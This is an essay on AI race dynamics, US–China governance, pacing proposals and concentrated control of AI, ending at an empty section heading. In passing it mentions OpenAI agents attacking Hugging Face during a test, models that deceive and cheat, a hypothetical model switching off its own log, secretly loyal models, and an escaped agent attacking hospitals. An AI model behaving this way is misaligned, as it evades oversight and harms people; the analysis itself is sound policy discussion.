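| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Accident |

Bostrom's remedy for the first type is "preventive policing" so effective that almost nobody could carry out an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious behavior, and estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. For dangers from competing states, he proposes a global authority that could make those states cooperate. Governments would have to build either system in advance, because the warning might come only days before the disaster.

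The surveillance argument is therefore mainly about misuse. He makes his most relevant point about accidents in a note, where he says that as more people become able to take a risky step, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty. Suppose ten AI companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An authority that could veto all ten releases could greatly reduce that chance if it judged models well. But if it approved the same faulty design for every company, the failures would no longer be independent, and all ten could fail at once.

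Central control would help less with a danger that nobody suspects. Bostrom defines the accidental type of danger as one in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks. A stronger government would make the same mistake unless it also had better information.

Strong central control may not help with racing either. Bostrom describes a leading AI developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless competitor. A government could stop such a race among its own companies, but not one between itself and a rival state. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance and policing could as easily worsen conflicts between states as ease them, and notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

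Bostrom argues that if a single attack could kill billions, a state that refused the necessary controls out of respect for privacy would endanger everyone else, however admirable its institutions. Democracies would find this argument hard to answer if a technology made such an attack possible. But Bostrom draws no conclusion about whether democratic or authoritarian government is better. He gives "no judgment" on whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers, which include helping despots survive rebellion and creating a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" that a later ruler could switch on. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the surveillance system can operate. That would be easier to arrange in a country that already has independent courts and legislatures.

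### The environmental precedent

Political scientists have already tested a version of this argument on climate change and pollution, which also require costly action now to prevent harm later. They use the term "authoritarian environmentalism" for environmental policy made from above with little public participation. Its appeal is that a government can act quickly if it doesn't have to win over voters or industry.

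China's environmental record provides some support for strong central control. Li and Shapiro (2022) credit the Chinese state with the ability to set targets, help green technologies develop and build infrastructure, all of which matter for climate policy. Beeson (2017), in *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative*, noted that China had invested more in renewable energy than any other country, although it was also one of the largest polluters. After the government declared war on smog, fine-particle pollution fell by roughly 40% in the decade from 2013.

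Gilley (2012), however, found in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change* that the approach was better at producing plans and rules than at achieving their intended results.

Local officials are a large part of the reason, because pressure from above gave them an incentive to cheat, as it did with economic growth figures. In 2010, some local governments in China cut off electricity to homes and factories to meet a five-year energy-efficiency target due that year. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Staff in Linfen, a coal city, tampered with the city's monitors about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. The central government caught and punished the culprits in both cities.

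For AI, the outputs would be registered models and completed safety tests, and the outcome would be models that don't cause disasters. Central control has one advantage with AI, because a ministry can watch a dozen AI companies more closely than tens of thousands of factories. But satellites and foreign scientists can check whether Chinese air is getting cleaner, while outsiders have no comparable way to check whether an AI company has hidden a bad test result.

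Gilley's finding predates most of the improvement in China's air. *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0* (Xiang and Lo, 2024) describes a gradual transition in how China governs the environment. *Authoritarian Environmentalism* (Wang, 2022), written for Human Rights Watch, goes further than Gilley and calls climate action without human rights "fundamentally ineffective". That is too strong, given the cleaner air and the solar farms. Li and Shapiro ask the better question of whether the social and political burden would be more than many Western democracies would willingly bear.

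### Democracies can stop things too

Democratic governments, like authoritarian ones, can require approval before a product is released. They license aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines, and they can stop a company from selling a product even after investors have spent billions on it. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had allowed it. West Germany, where the damage was worst, was also a democracy, so Americans were protected by an agency with the legal power to refuse approval and an official willing to use it, rather than by democracy alone.

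Democracies can also act quickly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, China grounded the model the next day, the European Union on March 12, and the United States on March 13. China acted first, which supports the argument for central control, but the US regulator already had the power to ground aircraft and acted only two days later.

The larger difference is how long it takes to create those powers. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final ones three months later. Zhang notes that the rules required a security assessment before launch for services that could influence public opinion. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, and no American statute yet requires comparable approval for an AI model. A strong state can therefore make rules faster, which is a real advantage with a technology that changes every few months.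 But Zhang judged that China's rules gave the public little protection. They left out companies' internal and industrial uses of AI, and the assessments concentrated on content.

### The power to hurry

A state that can order a company to stop can also order it to speed up. Zhang thinks China's government has little commitment to strict AI regulation because it is also the industry's investor, supplier and customer. The government has urged the "whole of society" to develop AI without necessarily taking effective precautions, which she warned could lead to accidents and even disasters. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

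The claim that a strong state will override investors for the sake of safety is weaker when the state is itself an investor, because it then has its own reasons to want the launch to go ahead. In the example of the model that copies itself, the engineers might persuade a minister to delay the launch. But if the minister wanted to release the model before an American rival released its own, the engineers would have no one else to appeal to.

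Zhang's other main finding is that China's technology policy swings between laxity and crackdown. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a Project Syndicate interview, she said regulators let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny for more than a decade. The crackdown that began in 2020 then cost technology companies over $1 trillion in market value. In her view it had few if any good effects, and it seems to have strengthened the already dominant companies. Yan (2025), in *High Wire*, a review of Zhang's book, dates the end of the crackdown to spring 2022. By 2023 the economy was in a slump and officials were courting the industry again.

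Zhang blames the swings partly on bad news moving slowly up the bureaucracy, so that leaders often act late and then drastically. She sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) also finds cycles, but attributes them to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy. It describes a "Go-Go Era" of light regulation and heavy investment from 2017 and a "Crackdown Era" from 2020.

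Policy swings matter for preventing accidents because a dangerous model might arrive during a lax period. China tightened and then loosened its policy within about three years under the same leader, which undercuts the claim that leaders who face no elections plan more steadily. Elections also cause reversals. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

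Zhang made her criticisms in early 2024, and Chinese policy may have become stricter since then. After Xi's 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in the DigiChina forum that the government would test models more before release and limit what companies could publish. Zhang and the Carnegie Endowment give reason to wonder whether such rules would survive the next economic slump.

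## Whether a democratic lead buys time for safety or speeds up the race

Rice wants the United States to stay ahead of China by developing AI quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants it to stay ahead, but partly because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken. In his view, the lead protects people from accidents only if the leader uses some of its lead time for safety work. Critics reply that competing to get and keep a lead makes developers careless.

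### The lead as a safety margin

In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if American and Chinese developers are level, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going and little reason to stop. He called the usual objection to American AI laws, that China will pull ahead if the United States slows down, "absolutely correct". But he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its systems safe and still be in the lead.

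A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide, so Amodei prefers export controls on advanced chips, which slow China without speeding up US developers. He acknowledged that this plan "may be futile" and that it involves real trade-offs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made much the same argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which warned that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. In May 2026, Anthropic turned the argument into a policy proposal, calling for democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argued that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expected talks with China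 about safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

Chinese developers will build similar models later, so the extra time from an American lead prevents accidents in China only if American companies publish what they learn about controlling such models. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, so his argument allows for such sharing. The companies would have to share their safety research freely while guarding their chips and models, but safety research is not always easy to separate from the knowledge they want to protect.

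### How long the lead is

Anthropic's estimate that the lead is at least several months dates from May 2026. In November, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has some reason to make the lead look fragile, because that strengthens its case for chip controls.

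The American lead over China would be growing if it depended only on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce about 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, using restricted chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, and training models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anyone who stole the parameters of the best American model could wipe out most of the lead at once, so the lead depends on American computer security as much as on American research.

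Copying also makes it harder to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American developers slow down. A six-month slowdown might then shorten the lead by less than six months, which supports Amodei's case.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the opposing argument, that racing itself causes accidents. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

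A team with capability c and a level of precautions s scores c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems are never used.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

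Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know these numbers, and enmity is 1, so a win for the leader is worth nothing to the follower. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.3. But the follower would then cut its own safety to just under 0.2, because that beats the leader's score and gives it nearly a 20% chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too. It can stop at 0.3, because the follower could then match its score only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

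If enmity is only 0.5, the follower gets half the value of a success even if the leader achieves it. The leader can then keep its safety at 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same to it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by cutting safety. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This formula supports part of each side's case. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, as Amodei hopes, but greater enmity makes it less careful. If chip controls made the American lead 50% longer but also doubled the enmity between the two countries, the leader's safety level would fall by a quarter.

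The table shows the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to skimping on safety.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
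| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful remedy was to encourage teams to merge. A government that brought all its AI companies under one authority would have a similar effect, which favors central control, at least within one country.

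Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. This finding need not count against open societies, because the model deals with information about capabilities, while Rice's argument is about failures. A law could require companies to report faults without requiring them to announce how close they are to their next breakthrough.

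The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one all-or-nothing disaster, so no team in it can learn from a small accident, yet Rice's argument rests mainly on learning from accidents. The model also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, but a team that underestimated it would skimp on safety even without a rival.

People in a laboratory behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it added to the participant's risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' willingness to take risks did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also mattered.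 A game between volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits Drexel and Withers's worry about countries that are slightly behind. An American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, are reasons not to race. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that sees itself losing has every reason to take desperate measures. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

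They also disagree about what kind of game the two countries are playing. Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The two games differ in how a country ranks four outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
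|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

Only the top two rows differ, but that changes what a sensible government should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better. In the trust dilemma, if these ranks are treated as payoffs, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections, hotlines and other ways of checking on a rival could prevent a race by raising that estimate.

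Whether winning the race alone is better than holding back together depends on how dangerous the technology is. Winning alone is worse if the winner will probably lose control of its own AI, but it looks better if the danger is small. In 2025 Amodei did not think the evidence of danger was "anywhere near strong enough" to make two competing superpowers stop, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce that evidence. So people who disagree about racing partly disagree about how likely accidents are.

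In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing think, and that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race. If so, the United States could create the competitor it fears. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has similarly warned that a zero-sum view of the contest encourages developers to cut corners on safety.

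Racing may also undermine Rice's argument directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to have a proper public debate about the risks. Companies already have commercial reasons to hide their methods. If a government also came to see frontier models as weapons, it might classify the results of safety tests, and reporters and legislators would lose access to the failures that Rice counts on them to expose.

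The weak point in the case against racing is the claim that cooperation is "achievable", as Katzke and Futerman put it. Amodei described relations between the United States and China as anarchy, with no law above the two countries, whereas Congress can hold American companies to the same rules. He guessed that treaties might make things perhaps 10% safer and thought that gain worth having. Even if both governments would prefer to hold back together, each needs a way to check that the other is doing so.

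### Amodei's plan to slow down

For most of his career as a chief executive, Amodei did not ask the industry to slow down. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, he still thought a slowdown was basically impossible in January 2026, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, but he changed his mind within the year.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026) borrowed the title phrase for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He said he had changed his mind because companies had begun to use AI to build better AI, which made progress much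 faster, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
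3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step would make several American competitors more like one team, which is the remedy Armstrong and colleagues recommended. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the essay soon after it appeared, according to Puel.

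Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He said the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those behaviors.

The year or two of slowing that Amodei wants is at least as long as the whole American lead. In his 2025 example, the United States would have used a quarter of its lead on safety. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, that is between six weeks and three months. At the same rate, a full year of slowing would need a four-year lead. Even Anthropic's target for 2028, a lead of 12 to 24 months, would provide only three to six months. The plan can produce the time Amodei wants only if the United States uses nearly all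 of its lead, if chip controls hold China back in the meantime, or if China slows down too.

### What six weeks can do

History gives little reason to expect a leader to slow down voluntarily. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience. The comparison is imperfect because the war against Japan gave the project another reason to hurry.

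Anthropic has now provided a small counterexample. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

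He also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each AI helps to build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. The table compares those estimates with the time available and the time wanted.

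| Quantity | Time |
|---|---|
| American lead, by Amodei's estimate | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Slowing that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk | A year or two |
| Slowing that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |
| Effect of the six-week training delay on the arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Effect of a 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | 2–4 weeks |
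| Effect of a 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement | 2–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in Lifland's model because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have a larger effect, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not independent support for Lifland's. Lifland acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain and that the two-to-three-day figure is probably a little low.

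These figures measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, not how much safer it would be. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in the company's security, the delay will be worthwhile even if it postpones superintelligence by only three days. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether they will do so. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a point in its normal cycle when it needed its computers for something else.

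The delay also shows that a country's lead is different from a company's. Six weeks is a little under a quarter of a six-month lead over China, close to the share that Amodei proposed in 2025. But OpenAI and Google did not have to stop when Anthropic did, so the American lead over China may not have shrunk at all. The delay did reduce Anthropic's lead over other American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone can lose its place to a domestic rival long before China catches up. The United States can therefore use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together, which requires an agreement among them or a government order.

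Neither looked likely in September. Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies had not agreed whether to limit model capabilities, the computing power used for research or something else. President Trump had indicated he was not interested, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and competition law might stop companies from coordinating. Leicht thought that if a single major developer refused to join, the risk would be almost as great as before. There has been some progress since. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on AI recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

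### Critics from both directions

Some people object that slowing down helps China. Amodei made this argument himself in 2025 and again in January 2026. He now answers, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is a good answer for a delay of six weeks or even three months, but not for the year or two he wanted in September, unless chip controls worked much better than they have so far.

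Other critics think the plan is far too timid. Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, his *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would fall back on the American lead and resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

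Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The commenter RogerDearnaley defended this position with rough numbers. A careful company might believe that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it wins the race and 60% if someone else does. In that case, dropping out alone would make the world less safe. The arithmetic is correct, but both probabilities could fall if the careful company's presence makes everyone hurry, and the world might then be safer with a slower race that the careful company loses. Any company could also use this argument to justify staying in the race, because each can believe that it is the careful one.

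China objects that Amodei asks for both cooperation and containment. His September essay urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing AI will eventually need China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering".

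State media collected some of these comments. The comments serve China's interests as plainly as Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic's, but they still point to a real difficulty. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, chip controls lengthen the lead, which makes the winner more careful, but they may also increase enmity, which makes the winner less careful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

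The Cold War suggests that rivals can restrict trade and still cooperate on safety. Western countries limited technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades, yet the United States signed arms-control treaties with it in 1972 and 1987. But serious talks on limiting nuclear missiles began only when the Soviet Union was close to matching the American arsenal. This is some evidence against Anthropic's view that talks go best when one side is far ahead, since a country that is far behind may see a proposed freeze as a way to keep it there.

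### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Less than two weeks after Beijing rejected Amodei's plan, the U.S. and Chinese governments made a modest agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same two measures but used the term "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two texts and explained that this is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the White House's promise that the dialogue would meet by November.

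As worded, the agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI. It includes no common safety tests, inspections or provisions on chips. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". On this occasion Xi, the unelected leader, sounded more worried about loss of control than Trump did. The article noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

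The incident channel could still help with accidents that cross borders. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, a quick call from Washington could help Chinese engineers stop it and could persuade Chinese officials that it was not an act of war. But the channel can help only if the government making the call knows about the accident and is willing to share what it knows. Local officials in China could hide an AI accident from Beijing, as officials in Wuhan did with early Covid cases, and an American company could hide one from Washington.

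Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Leicht and Singer had suggested in September that China's opposition to slowing down might soften as its companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. They also warned that verification science is young and that it is not yet clear what inspectors could technically check. Until inspectors can check much more, each government has to guess whether the other is holding back, and a wrong guess matters more when the lead is short.

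## How concentrated control can weaken correction in a democracy

A country can hold free elections while a few executives and officials make the important decisions about its most powerful AI. Rice's argument depends on Congress and reporters finding out when something goes wrong. If only a few people know about a fault and all have reasons to keep quiet, an accident could stay hidden for a long time in a democracy too.

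### What outsiders can see

The table shows how much different groups can find out about frontier AI in the United States.

| Who | Inside an AI company | Inside a classified government program |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Test results, logs and internal arguments, though often only for their own project | The same, for those with security clearances |
| Reporters | What the company publishes, what employees leak and what comes out in court | Mostly leaks, and the government can prosecute the leakers |
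| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony, once someone sues | Much less, because the government can claim that disclosure would harm national security |
| Congress | Whatever a committee subpoenas, if the committee's majority wants it | Briefings, sometimes for only a few members, who can't discuss them in public |
| Voters | What the others have made public | Almost nothing |

Employees see the most of what happens inside an AI company, and everyone else largely depends on them for information. Companies know this, and until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice within days of press reports, which were possible only because some former employees were willing to risk a lot of money.

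Courts can force a company to hand over documents that no reporter could get. But someone has to sue first, and people sue when they know they have been hurt and by whom. A near miss has no victim, so a court may never hear of it. Courts have even more trouble examining classified programs. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash from the victims' widows. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained no important secrets.

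Voters can react only to what the others have found, and elections happen too rarely to keep up with new models. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country full of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to act. He still welcomed the public worry that troubles Rice, calling it "democratic accountability working as it should".

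### Leaders who no longer need staff

AI could reduce the number of insiders who see most of what a government does. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to process them, and engineers to keep the computers running. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter, and leaders who expect that will hold back. If AI can do the same jobs, leaders no longer need these people's cooperation.

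Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader, whatever the law requires. Someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in tests, and the model might pass that loyalty on to others it helps build. Or a few people at the leading project could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.

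AI could replace staff on a large scale. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines millions of copies of one model, each working independently like a smart employee, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought in January 2026 that such AI might be only one or two years away. In June he wrote that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, so the replacement of staff has already begun.

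*AI-Enabled Coups* is about deliberate seizures of power, but replacing people with AI also matters for accidents, because the people who might refuse an illegal order are often the same people who would notice a fault. For example, a junior engineer might find that a new model sometimes switches off its own log, but a company that uses AI to read the logs may not employ that engineer.

Managers can hide a fault more easily when fewer people are able to report it. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 people can see a model's test results, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting a fault that managers want to hide. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only ten people can see the results, the chance falls to about 18%.

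AI could also make hiding a fault harder. A monitoring system can check every log and, unlike an employee, has no job to lose by reporting a fault. A law could require companies to build systems that report serious faults to an outside body. Davidson and his co-authors recommend similar safeguards against coups. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups.

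However, these safeguards depend on who controls the training. Review by two hundred copies of the same model is also closer to one independent check than to two hundred, because the copies will tend to miss the same things. If the fault is in the monitoring system itself, a company with few human staff may have nobody who would notice. A leader who replaced people with AI to gain control could therefore lose control of the AI.

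### Amodei on governments and companies

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI but has warned that they could misuse it. He worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. With a drone army, a handful of people could use force without anyone else's cooperation. He rejects democracies using AI for mass surveillance of their own people or propaganda against them. He has proposed new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, since AI may create situations that existing law doesn't cover. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him asking for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone".

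After warning about authoritarian governments, he turned to his own industry and wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In his June essay he compared AI companies to the East India Company and to the American corporations of the late 19th century, which grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. He concluded that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks.

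Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a stake in the matter. The Decoder noted that it had a US defense contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude through Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers track people down. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic's products might strengthen autocracy at home. Most of the warnings about concentrated control concern deliberate abuse, but limiting the power of one person or office would also help with accidents, provided that the people who share control can see the safety evidence and are free to disclose it.

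### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing gives an unusually clear picture of control at a frontier company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes three kinds of stock that matter for votes:

- A single founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it, and they keep its vote even if they give away nearly all of their other stock.
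- Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. The Trust uses this share to elect a majority of the board.
- Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. The filing warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

The arrangement has some limits. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. They lose this share of the vote once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders keeping control is also fairly common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

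Founders' control of an AI company can make accidents either less or more likely. Founders who can outvote investors are freer to put safety first, which made it easier for Anthropic to postpone training its next model. But the same founders could decide to hurry, and public shareholders could not stop them.

The Trust is Anthropic's main internal check, but its independence is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought it looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its four current members are a health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, and the head of CNAS, Richard Fontaine. Even if they judge character very well, they may still need Anthropic's engineers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

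A board's formal powers can have little effect in practice, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees are an important check on leaders, but in this case they undid the board's check on Altman.

Selling shares brings some outside scrutiny. Outsiders learned much more from the filing about who could outvote whom. Investors can also sue a public company that misleads them about serious risks, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. But shareholder lawsuits mostly punish false statements, so they give a company a reason to describe its risks in broad terms as well as to be honest.

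### The secret testing framework

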